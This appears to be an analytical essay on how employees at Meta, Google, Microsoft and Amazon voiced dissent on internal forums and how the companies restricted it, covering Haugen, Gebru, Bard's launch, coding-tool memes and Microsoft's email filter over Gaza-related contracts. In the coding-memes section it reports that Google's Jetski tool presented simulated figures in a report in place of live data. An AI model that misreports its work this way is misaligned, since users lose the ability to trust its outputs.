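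Separate groups are a mild restriction, since people can still post in them. But a spokesman said in a Reuters report, published by GDN Online as *Facebook announces curbs on internal debate of political issues*, that the new rules also applied to discussion of how executives handled politically sensitive content on Facebook itself. How to handle that content was one of the company's most important product decisions. Axios' *Facebook's latest headache* (2020) pointed out that almost everything at Facebook has a political side, including its machine-learning code, so moderators would struggle to separate charged topics from ordinary work.

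Some employees waited until they were leaving to speak openly. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired that autumn, used her last day to post a 7,800-word memo on the internal forum. She described evidence that political leaders were using the site to mislead and manipulate voters, according to *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021). Farewell posts were a custom at Facebook, though few were so long. Departing employees can be frank because the company has little power left to punish them, but they can't stay to answer questions or help fix the problem.

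### Haugen and the closing of the research groups

Frances Haugen was a product manager in Facebook's Integrity organization, which was responsible for making the company's sites safer. Gordon and Ortutay report that she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in 2021. Some of it showed that Instagram was harming some teenagers. Michigan Public (2021) reported that other documents recorded how employees had argued over company policy after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

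Haugen gave documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress and a group of news organizations received copies with some names blacked out, and five state attorneys general also got some of the documents, according to Fortune (2021). She accused Facebook's leaders of repeatedly putting the company's image and profits ahead of the public good. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, replied that Facebook would not commission such research if it did not want to address the questions. Executives also said she had picked documents to make the company look bad.

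The research is better evidence for openness than the leak is. Facebook's researchers had looked for harm, found some and written it down where many colleagues could read it. Haugen had not done most of this work herself, but access to the files let her put together a picture of the company's problems. By her account, though, executives knew about the harm and did too little. Employees could share evidence with each other on Workplace, but they could not make executives act on it. Haugen got public attention only by going outside the company, and in Heath's judgement the documents still had not led to meaningful changes in the products by November 2021.

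In October 2021 Facebook told employees that it would restrict who could read discussion groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. According to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company said that leaks made its safety teams less effective, hurt their morale, put employees who worked on sensitive subjects at risk, and led outsiders to misunderstand complicated questions.

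The new system, called the Integrity Umbrella, used a list of just over 6,000 Integrity employees, roughly 9% of the company, and some people in related departments. Anyone on the list could join a private Integrity group automatically. Everyone else had to fill in a form and give a specific reason.

Several employees immediately noticed that the system would not have stopped Haugen, because she worked in Integrity and would have been on the list. It did reduce the number of people who could copy documents in the future. But most of the people it shut out were employees like the engineers who build other parts of Facebook, who might need the research to avoid causing the same harm again.

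Facebook also tightened control over the research. Senior leaders asked for reports to go through another review before authors shared them, even in private groups, and told some researchers to separate what their data supported from their opinions. Ten of the 70 talks already approved for an internal research conference got a second, stricter review. The company pulled two talks days before the conference, one about efforts to combat hate speech and bullying and the other about how researchers can cope when their employer always gets bad press.

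Andrew Bosworth, soon to be chief technology officer, made the best case for closing groups in a long post on October 20. He said that as the company grew, employees were less likely to stumble on anything useful, while the drawbacks of openness had grown. People who came across a discussion without its background could easily misread it, so authors had to write every post for strangers. In a closed group, they could write freely to colleagues who already knew the subject. Bosworth feared that Facebook would otherwise become a company where "everything is open but nobody is talking".

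Bosworth was right that a wide audience can make people write less. But low odds of finding something useful don't settle whether openness is worthwhile, because a rare discovery might be worth a lot, and his argument leaves that out. In a hypothetical example, employees outside a safety team read 10,000 of its posts and find only one that matters. At a minute per post and $100 an hour, the reading costs about $17,000. That is a waste if the post helps someone avoid a $5,000 mistake, but well worth it if the post prevents a $1 million fault. This calculation leaves out the harm from leaks, which could be very large.

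Bosworth also thought it was reasonable to ask people to request access, but employees can only request studies they know exist. An engineer who has never heard of a study on teenagers may not realize that a new feature has the problem it describes.

The dozens of employee comments that Heath read overwhelmingly opposed the change. A senior engineer who had worked both inside and outside Integrity wrote that the rest of the company already understood safety problems poorly, and that isolating the discussions would make this worse and could harm users. Another employee predicted more leaks from disillusioned staff. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, thought the policy was "totally prudent" but would still lead to worse decisions. His view seems fair, because Facebook had a real problem with leaks, but the policy did more to keep safety research from its own engineers than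 from a future leaker like Haugen.

### The Community Engagement Expectations

In December 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) replaced its scattered rules with the Community Engagement Expectations, or CEE, which covered far more subjects than the abortion rule had. Lori Goler, the head of people, said the CEE would keep discussions respectful and productive. *Meta bans staff from discussing 'very disruptive' topics* (Robison, 2022) quotes a post in which she accepted the "trade-off" of allowing fewer kinds of expression, but thought it right for "the long-term health of our internal community". The company asked employees to focus on its mission, treat each other with respect and protect company information.

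| Company | What employees could not discuss at work | What they still could | Who took an exit offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, 2020 | Causes and candidates unrelated to its mission | The work itself, pay, working conditions, violations of law | About 60 people (5%) |
| Basecamp, 2021 | Society and politics, on the company's account | Politics tied to the business, such as privacy | At least 20 of 57 (35%) |
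| Meta, 2022 | Abortion, vaccine efficacy, pending legislation, elections, political movements, gun ownership and rights | The same topics, if their job required it | Meta made no offer |

Basecamp's exemption depended on the subject. Anyone there could discuss privacy, because the company's products raised privacy questions. Meta's exemption depends on the employee's job, so only people whose work involves elections can discuss them internally. Meta let employees write about restricted topics on their personal accounts, but discussing an internal fault there could mean leaking company information.

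Moderation under the CEE began when another employee flagged a comment. A human resources group called the Internal Community Relations team then checked it against the rules. The team deleted comments that it decided broke the rules, and sometimes posted a reminder in the thread. This is a sensible way to deal with insults in a company of 70,000 people. But an employee may flag a comment simply because they dislike its conclusion, and once the team deletes it, later readers cannot judge whether the decision was fair.

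Saima Akhter, the data scientist who said Meta had locked her out of its systems for two months, had also helped write a letter about the war in Gaza. It asked Meta to acknowledge Palestinian deaths and to be open about censorship inside the company and on its platforms. In *Meta employee calls out 'toxic' rules* (Royle, 2024), Akhter said nearly 500 employees signed the letter and nearly 100 added personal accounts. She said leaders then deleted it, along with copies in employees' emails and files, and never replied. The article includes only her account, without Meta's side.

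The part of the letter about Meta's platforms was a complaint about how the company's products worked. Human Rights Watch had published a 51-page report accusing Meta of "systemic and global" censorship of content supporting Palestinians. Meta said that after the October 7 attack it had removed more than 795,000 pieces of content for breaking its rules, which included a ban on praise for Hamas. Employees with access to the moderation systems could have helped find out how many of those removals were mistakes. If Akhter is right, the ban on disruptive topics stopped them from discussing the issue, and deleting the letter removed the record that nearly 500 people had raised it.

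### Criticizing people and criticizing decisions

On January 6, 2025, Zuckerberg announced on Workplace that Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, would join Meta's board. Some employees were pleased, but others pointed to a video of White slapping his wife in a nightclub. One assumed Meta had looked into his past and decided this was acceptable. The Internal Community Relations team deleted several critical comments, saying the Community Engagement Expectations (CEE) protected board members as well as colleagues. It also deleted some posts in which employees asked why it was deleting the criticism, according to 404 Media's *Facebook Deletes Internal Employee Criticism of New Board Member Dana White*.

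A spokesperson told HR Brew (2025) that Meta had left other critical comments up. Employees also protested on Workplace that week after the company loosened its public rules on hateful speech. "I wish I could resign in protest, but I've already resigned," one wrote, according to Fortune (2025). So Meta did not delete all criticism, even on a very sensitive subject.

A rule against criticizing colleagues can also restrict criticism of decisions. It clearly did in White's case, because the decision was about him and nobody could explain why it was bad without criticizing him. A technical decision is easier to separate from the people who made it. An employee could write "This test misses half the harmful posts" without criticizing a colleague. Adding "The safety team knew this and released the product anyway" would criticize colleagues, but it may also be the most important fact in the post,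 because it means the company has to fix how it approves releases as well as the test.

A careful author can describe what went wrong without naming anyone, which usually makes for a better post. This gets harder the more senior the decision-maker is, because everyone knows who approved the product. Detert and Edmondson also found that employees expect bosses to take criticism of a product personally. An engineer working under a rule like Meta's may reasonably worry that a manager will flag a technical objection as an attack. Meta could remove much of this worry by stating that evidence-based criticism of a decision is always allowed, even if it reflects badly on someone.

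### Dissent in 2026

Meta's employees were still complaining in 2026, but the most visible disputes were about jobs and reorganization. In May the company laid off about 8,000 people, 10% of its workforce, and moved thousands of others to new work on AI. In June an employee interrupted a livestream with a profane attack on the leaders of Meta's AI work, according to a WIRED report cited in *Meta employees clash with leadership over aggressive AI restructuring* (Shah, 2026).

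Bosworth told staff that morale was probably among the worst it had ever been, and compared it to the period after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data. In a later memo he wrote that leaders "did an atrocious job explaining the vision" for the new Applied AI unit, The Dallas Express (2026) reported. He promised more openness, a limit of about 20 direct reports for each manager, and more money for snacks, travel and events. He did not say that the reorganization itself was a mistake.

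Zuckerberg proposed a company-wide hackathon to raise morale, and several employees objected in internal discussions that they had no time for it. One was "literally preoccupied with keeping the lights on for my team", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own CTO Says Worker Morale Has Hit a Historic Low*. The complaint may be a warning about reliability, since a team that can barely keep its systems running has little time to look for faults in them. Meta could easily treat it as only a sign of low morale.

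## Doubts about AI products on Google's internal boards, 2020 to 2026

Google's employees have also used its mailing lists and message boards to argue that AI systems were unreliable or harmful. Colleagues can check these claims more easily than complaints about morale, because they can often try the system themselves. But the earliest of these disputes was about a research paper, and it ended with the paper's best-known author leaving the company.

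### Timnit Gebru and the language model paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of AI. In September 2020 Gebru began a paper with Emily Bender, a linguistics professor, on the risks of large language models, the technology behind later chatbots. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), they warned that training the models used a lot of energy, that the training text was too large to check properly for abusive material, and that the output was convincing enough to fool people. Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the paper contained no new experiments and that an academic who read it called it "middle of the road".

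In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the paper's flaws, but told him to read it to her rather than send it. Google later explained that managers had been guarded partly because they feared Gebru would spread their comments around the company. The open lists had therefore made managers less willing to share their criticisms with Gebru, who needed to answer them.

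On December 1 Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave after making arrangements for her team. The other, sent to an internal list called Brain Women and Allies, was mostly about diversity and her treatment, and told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". Platformer printed the full text of that email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment early, partly because of the email to the list.

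Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Calling her departure a resignation leaves out that she had offered to leave on certain conditions and at a later date.

The two sides also disagreed about the review. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had only one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper left out newer work on reducing the models' energy use and bias. Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had checked his papers only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

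More than 1,400 employees signed a protest letter. Google finished an inquiry in February 2021 and changed how it handled research and departures, but did not disclose its findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Around that time, Nicholas Carlini, another researcher, complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models. He said they had played down the problems it described and removed references to Google's technology.

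### Bard

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and hurried to produce a rival. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former employees and read internal documents for *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023). Employees said that leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that it might have to compromise. When Google scored products on their readiness for release, they still needed 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, meaning low bias.

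Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023 and announced its chatbot, Bard, in February. A demonstration contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the share price of Google's parent company fell almost 9%. On Memegen, the company's meme board, one employee wrote, "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic." The meme got many upvotes, according to Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023). Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023) described another meme, in which a bird covered its face beneath a complaint about rushing Bard out "in a panic". The votes did not show how many people doubted the chatbot and how many were angry about the layoffs.

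Pichai then asked all employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard, Business Insider reported. Maxwell and Langley (2023) reported in *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* that some employees took out their anger over the layoffs on the chatbot. About 80,000 employees had tried Bard by the time it opened to the public, according to Fortune (2023).

In internal discussions, one tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A colleague thought its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

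Employees raised the same doubt at an all-hands on March 2, through the question-voting tool Dory. In a top-rated question, one of them asked why search should be the first big use of language models, since they are good at producing human-sounding text but bad at keeping to facts. Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reported the answer from a recording. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on the product, said that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion. He conceded that Google couldn't stop people from using it like search, and said the company was working on ways to show users how confident Bard was in its answers.

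Krawczyk gave a useful answer to a precise question, although a month earlier Google had said it would put its new AI into products "starting with Search". When another employee asked what had really happened at the first demonstration, Pichai passed the question to Krawczyk, who gave a less helpful answer, that Bard had not launched yet.

In a risk evaluation submitted later that month, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21. In a memo to staff that day,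 Pichai warned that "things will go wrong."

### What the forums did about Bard

Employees found the problem, but the boards were only partly responsible because Google had organized the testing. A large and varied staff was well suited to the job. The 80,000 testers probably included hundreds of people who fly or dive, whereas a safety team of 20 might not have included any.

The posts did not show how often Bard gave dangerous advice. Suppose each of the 80,000 testers asked 20 questions, and one answer in 10,000 was dangerous. Testers would have seen 160 dangerous answers, enough for an alarming thread, though most of them would never have seen one. If ten million members of the public then asked 20 questions each, they would get 20,000 such answers. An employee could therefore fairly warn that the fault might kill someone, even if an executive was right to call it rare.

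It's unclear how many employees shared the concern, because Bloomberg gave no count of those who agreed with the note, and some of the 7,000 who viewed it must have just been curious. Other employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Elias reported a partial response from Pichai, who acknowledged the product's limitations and stressed that it was experimental. The label probably wasn't a concession to the testers, since leaders had reportedly settled on that approach in December. A disclaimer may persuade some people not to ask a chatbot about diving, but it does little to help anyone who has already followed its advice.

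Because the forums left a good record, reporters could show from screenshots that employees had described specific dangers before the launch. The US government later made a copy of Elias's article an exhibit in an antitrust case against Google.

The formal review also failed to stop the launch. The reviewers had the right expertise and sent their conclusion to a named person, but Google released Bard within weeks. Their conclusion may also have changed before it reached senior leaders. Gennai said she had passed on the risks, but it is unclear from her statement whether she also passed on the reviewers' judgement that Bard was not ready. The difference matters because leaders who are given only a list of risks can decide that each one is acceptable without having to reject the reviewers' verdict. Nobody could soften the February note in this way, because every reader saw the original words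 "please do not launch".

Many products didn't get a formal review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's work and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Ethics staff said it had become futile to speak up. Several employees also complained that Google had used its community guidelines to restrict the lists and channels where people once voiced doubts.

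Google may still have been right to release Bard. Pichai argued that such products improve as more people use them, and Bloomberg's account, published a month after the launch, did not describe anyone being harmed. But nothing in this case suggests that Google would have handled the doubts better if employees had left them to the reviewers instead of posting them on the boards.

### Jokes about coding tools

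By 2026 many of Google's engineers were using AI to write code, and Pichai said publicly that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. On Memegen, employees joked about how badly AI wrote it. 404 Media saw dozens of these memes, several from mid-May, around the time of Google's annual developer conference. One employee estimated that colleagues had posted between several hundred and a few thousand in a year, with more whenever Google announced a product, updated a model or its tools broke down.

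The most popular meme that 404 Media described, with more than 400 upvotes, was a screenshot of an exchange with Jetski, Google's internal coding tool. An employee had asked where the figures in a report came from, and Jetski replied that a secondary agent had simulated them instead of taking them from live systems. "Thanks Jetski, very useful report," the employee wrote across the image. Another meme, which more than 160 people liked, used a cheerful Barbie to represent an engineer making massive code changes with AI and a haunted J. Robert Oppenheimer to represent the colleagues who had to review them.

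An engineer's defect report can describe what they asked for, what they got and how to reproduce the error, which a colleague needs to fix it. But the report describes one person's experience, and people may stop reporting a fault they have come to think of as normal. A joke only becomes popular if other people get it, so an executive can learn from a joke's 400 upvotes that many employees find it believable that the company's own tool would make up data.

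Memes can also show that official figures are misleading. One employee told 404 Media that staff felt pressure to inflate their estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. He said that the bottleneck was now testing and human review, and no longer writing code. An executive who saw only the estimates of time saved might think all was well. The Oppenheimer meme pointed to the burden on reviewers, which those estimates could easily miss, and to a possible safety problem, because tired reviewers with too much code to read will let more mistakes through.

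But an upvote is weak evidence, because some people upvote a meme after Jetski has invented figures for them, and others because it's funny. Memes also don't show how often the tool fails or at which tasks. The Jetski screenshot was unusually useful because it included the exchange, which gave an engineer a place to start investigating. A sensible manager would also have asked the people who upvoted it whether the same thing had happened to them.

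A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to "vigorously test and critique" internal tools and improves the tools in response. The spokesperson also said it was critical to keep "humans in the loop". After publication, Google asked the site to use a version of its statement without that line, according to an editor's note that Willison (2026) quoted. The line was about the work that the Oppenheimer meme described, though Google may have had an innocent reason for dropping it.

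Google's leaders probably already knew about the tools' weaknesses. In April, Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* carried a Bloomberg report that some engineers preferred Claude Code, made by Google's rival Anthropic, although Google barred most employees from using it. Google also reportedly thought Claude was better at coding and was forming a "strike team" to catch up (Android Authority, *Skeptical of AI-coded software?*, 2026). By September, Google was letting its engineers use Claude within a quota, according to *Google finally giving engineers Claude feels more honest than heroic* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on a Business Insider report. There is no sign that the memes caused this change.

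AI tools also did some jobs well. In October 2026, researchers from Google and elsewhere described a coding model they had trained on Google's internal data. Some tasks took half as long with it, according to Yamashita (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site ITmedia. This is compatible with the memes, since engineers have little reason to joke about a tool when it saves them time.

### What leaked posts leave out

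Leaked posts are a biased sample of what employees write. People post more readily on a meme board when something annoys them, and a post leaks only if someone cares enough to risk sending it to a reporter. Emanuel Maiberg, who wrote the 404 Media story, redrew every meme so that Google could not trace his sources. He wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that he had heard of past firings over Memegen posts but could not confirm them.

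After the story appeared, Amazon employees contacted Maiberg about similar jokes on their company's Slack. In *Sloppenheimer* (Maiberg, 2026), one of them described the meme channel as a place to blow off steam, "so it skews negative", and said that opinions there were more varied than the jokes suggested. Maiberg got another story about employees mocking AI, and he invited readers at other companies to send him more. Asking for tips is a good way to find news, but it can't show what employees at these companies typically think.

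Problems that employees raise and fix quietly rarely become news. Before Gebru left, her team noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to assume that an engineer was a man. A member of the team had what Simonite called a "quiet chat" with an engineer on the project. After more conversations, Google stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. The public knows about this fix mainly because a reporter was investigating why Gebru had left.

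The bias could be very large. Suppose employees post 1,000 technical doubts in a year, and the company fixes 900 and ignores 100. If one in ten of the ignored doubts leaks but only one in 1,000 of the fixed ones does, the public will hear of about ten failures and one success. The company will seem to ignore about 90% of doubts, when it ignores 10%. Only Google has the posts and repair records that would show how often it fixed what its employees complained about, and even those would leave out doubts that people kept to themselves.

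## Cloud contract protests and controlled channels at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, 2021 to 2025

The largest internal disputes of the next few years were about how Israel's government and military used the cloud computing (storage and processing power in remote data centres) that the companies sold. Employees mostly could not see that use for themselves, whereas Google's employees could try Bard or Jetski and see what went wrong.

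### The contracts and the campaigns

In 2021, Israel's government awarded Google and Amazon a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus for cloud infrastructure and AI tools. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, Google has said the work is mainly for civilian ministries, while critics say the contract allows military and surveillance uses. Amazon has said little except that it serves customers "wherever they are located", Palmer reported in *Amazon fires employee for protesting company's work with Israel*.

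Microsoft had separate contracts with Israel's defence ministry. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it provided the ministry with software, professional services, its Azure cloud platform, and AI services such as translation. It had also given Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and had refused some requests.

Employees at Google and Amazon campaigned against Nimbus under the name No Tech for Apartheid. In May 2021, more than 500 Amazon employees signed an internal letter asking the company to cut its business ties with the Israeli military, according to TechYes' *Hundreds of Amazon employees call for Jeff Bezos and Andy Jassy to support Palestine*. Windows Central's *Is my work killing kids?* reported that a petition by the Microsoft campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, had over 1,500 employee signatures by May 2025. One member estimated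 that the campaign had about 200 regular supporters, including current and former employees. Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees.

These were ethical objections, like the earlier ones to Project Maven, but they depended heavily on what the military was actually doing with the technology. Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, and it would not read customers' files on Azure to find out. Employees could therefore argue about the contracts for months on an internal forum without anyone being able to establish this.

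### The sit-ins at Google

On April 16, 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest against Nimbus and their working conditions. Google called the police, fired 28 people, and later fired more. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima put the total in the dozens.

Two days after the sit-ins, Pichai sent staff a note that was mostly about reorganizing Google's AI teams. Near the end he praised the company's culture of open discussion, then told employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Few employers would let protesters occupy an executive's office, and Google could have disciplined them without mentioning debate. Pichai's statement covered much more than sit-ins, and employees had to guess whether a question about Nimbus at an all-hands counted as politics or as a question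 about a Google contract.

Day and Ford's *Microsoft asked FBI for help tracking Palestinian protests* reports that the number of Google employees who worried about these sales "thinned considerably" after the firings. Some of the critics had lost their jobs, and others may have stopped saying what they thought. Google's notice against political opinions on Memegen dates from the same year.

### What Ask changed

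Google replaced Dory with Ask in the same month as the sit-ins, though there is no sign that the protests prompted the change. In Ask, employees voted on AI summaries of questions instead of the original questions.

Google argued that leaders could now hear from more people. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that employees had wanted leaders to address more questions on a wider range of subjects. Google reported that participation had doubled, which is a real gain, but the share of employees asking questions would still be below 2%.

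The employees who complained of softer questions also told Business Insider that the tool omitted parts of the questions. One accused executives of trying to "dodge damaging context". Another thought the wording made no difference, because executives had been giving vague answers at TGIF for years. Still, staff can recognize an evasion more easily when the question is precise.

In this invented example, three employees ask about a rushed product.

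| Invented question | Votes |
|---|---|
| Did the safety team ask for a delay, and who refused it? | 300 |
| Why do we release products before they are ready? | 60 |
| Could we have longer test periods? | 40 |

An AI tool might merge these into "How do we balance speed and quality in our launches?", and the same people might give it 400 votes. An executive could answer that at length without saying whether anyone had refused a delay. Nobody could tell from the total that 300 of the 400 voters wanted to know one specific thing.

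Exact wording matters most when a question contains a technical argument. The employee who asked about Bard on Dory in March 2023 began by writing that Bard and ChatGPT were "large language models, not knowledge models", according to Fortune (2023). The question was about that distinction, and Jack Krawczyk had to respond to it. If the question had been summarized as "What is our strategy for Bard and search?", he could have answered with a list of product plans.

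A merged question also has no single author. This could protect the employees who ask, since names from Google's Dory were leaked in 2017. But a manager who wants to fix a fault needs to talk to whoever found it, and has to search the original questions for that person.

Merging similar questions can also help employees raise a technical concern. If 40 specialists worried about a battery split their votes evenly between two versions of the same question, each version gets 20 votes, and a summary would combine all 40. Merging becomes a problem when the tool combines the battery question with general complaints about quality. Google could have kept most of the benefit by also letting employees vote on the original questions and reading out the most popular original with each summary. The spokesperson said that Ask was still experimental and that executives continued to face direct questions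 on tough issues.

Kiferbaum, who left Google in 2023, wrote a month before Ask arrived that employees could no longer ask questions that had once been acceptable. He thought this was damaging Google's products, especially its Gemini AI. The link is plausible, but he had left before the Gemini failure he was writing about. His example of being shouted down is from a 2017 training session, where he doubted that telling people not to say "guys" would do anything about unequal pay. Most of the people shouting were colleagues, so executives were not the only ones who made it harder to ask questions.

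### Microsoft's forums and its email filter

Microsoft's main internal forum is Viva Engage, an enterprise social network that it also sells. Microsoft describes it as a way for leaders and employees to talk, including in "Ask Me Anything" sessions. After October 7, 2023, employees argued about the war in Gaza in chat rooms, in meetings with human resources and in question sessions with executives. Jewish employees complained of rising antisemitism, while Palestinian employees and their supporters said executives were ignoring their welfare. In 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had organized a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and said they had broken internal policies.

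In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud service had risen sharply during the war. Employees raised the findings in a forum for senior leaders. Then, at a town hall livestreamed to the whole company, a group about 15 feet from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, revealed T-shirts that together spelled out "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?" Nadella kept talking about new products while two men led the group out, according to an AP story in Fortune (2025). Microsoft told the AP it provided "many avenues for all voices to be heard".

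Employees did use those avenues. Day and Ford reported that nearly all the top-ranked questions for an all-employee event in May were about Microsoft's work with Israel, and that executives did not address the subject, even though an open vote is supposed to make it embarrassing for leaders to ignore popular questions. The ranking doesn't show that most employees cared, because a few hundred organized people can dominate it if hardly anyone else votes.

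By then the campaign had moved beyond question sessions. Two engineers who had already decided to leave Microsoft interrupted its 50th anniversary event in April, and two employees emailed thousands of colleagues. On May 19 Joe Lopez, an engineer, stood on his chair during Nadella's speech at the company's developer conference and accused him of enabling war crimes. Lopez also sent a mass email blaming his protest on the "silence" of the company's leaders, according to *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails'* (Beatrice Nolan, 2025). Microsoft fired him that evening.

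Two days later, employees noticed that some of their emails were arriving hours late or not at all. They sent each other test messages to find out why, and The Intercept (2025) saw the results:

- Emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" did not go through normally.
- Emails containing "Palestinian" or a deliberate misspelling of "Palestine" seemed unaffected.
- Emails mentioning Israel went through at once.

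Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that the company had taken measures. He said employees had sent political emails to tens of thousands of colleagues over the previous few days. He called mass email on any subject "not related to work" inappropriate and said Microsoft had a forum for people who had opted in to political issues.

An opt-in forum is a reasonable place for political argument, and an inbox is hard to ignore. But Microsoft's filter was poorly suited to controlling mass emails. It looked for particular words, so it caught messages between two colleagues, while a campaigner could get a mass email through by misspelling "Palestine". Microsoft could instead have held any email to more than, say, 500 people until someone approved it. The mass emails were also about contracts that Microsoft had signed, so it is odd to call them unrelated to work.

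A word filter can easily catch emails raising technical concerns. An engineer who wanted to warn a colleague that a translation tool mishandled Arabic reports from Gaza, or that a safety filter missed posts praising genocide, would have used the blocked words. The engineer might not have known that the email was delayed, and could have taken the lack of a reply as a lack of interest. Amazon had considered a similar filter for a planned staff chat app, which would have banned words including "union", "living wage" and "restrooms", according to Fortune's *No 'union,' 'living wage,' or 'restrooms'* (2022).

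Microsoft deleted some internal posts about the protests and asked the FBI for information about the protesters, but it reinstated two employees it had suspended for sending mass emails. Brad Smith, its president, told Day and Ford that employees were welcome to discuss the issue internally, but that the company had to enforce rules about where they did so.

In August, protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, and police arrested 20 people there, most of whom had never worked for the company. On August 26 a group occupied Smith's office. Police arrested seven people, and Microsoft fired two employees who had taken part, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli. LeadDev reported that the company then dismissed two more protesters, Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan. Stocktwits' *Microsoft Fires 2 Employees Involved In Sit-in at President Brad Smith's Office* reported that Smith said the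 employees should have raised the matter through internal channels or a petition. Their campaign had already tried both, though his comment is fair as a criticism of occupying an office.

### What led Microsoft to cut off services

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft told employees that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The decision came after the protests and an investigation by the Guardian.

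| 2025 | What happened | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | The AP reports on Azure; employees question leaders and disrupt events | Publishes a review on May 15 that found no evidence of harm or broken terms |
| August 6 | The Guardian reports that the military stores Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure | Orders a second review on August 15, led by an outside law firm |
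| Late August | Protesters camp at headquarters and occupy Smith's office | Fires four employees |
| September 25 | The second review supports parts of the Guardian's report | Disables some services |

According to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, the unit was Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency that had used Azure to store calls that Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

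In his memo to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the Guardian. He explained that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. He did not mention the protests, but this is only weak evidence that they had no effect, since he is unlikely to have wanted to credit a campaign whose members had occupied his office a month earlier.

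Microsoft said it carried out the first of its two reviews in response to employee and public concerns about media reports. Reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found nothing wrong. In the second review, they again did not access the customer's files and searched Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, emails and messages. This time they found evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. They probably found it because the Guardian had told them which unit to look at and what it was storing. Microsoft wrote that the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations".

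The employees' protests were enough to get an investigation, and the Guardian supplied the facts that made the next investigation succeed. The protests probably also made the Guardian's report harder for Microsoft to play down, though nobody can measure this because the encampment came between the report and the decision. The press also influenced the protests. Lopez contacted the campaign after reading articles about the military's use of Azure, though other members said they started reading about it only after seeing colleagues demonstrate.

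The campaign got much less than it asked for. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry and its cybersecurity work for Israel. In October, Scott Sutfin-Glowski, an engineer who had worked at Microsoft for 13 years, resigned. He told colleagues in a letter that most of the 635 military subscriptions the AP had counted were still active and that executives would not discuss the war. A year after the encampment, the campaigners were still demanding a complete break, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

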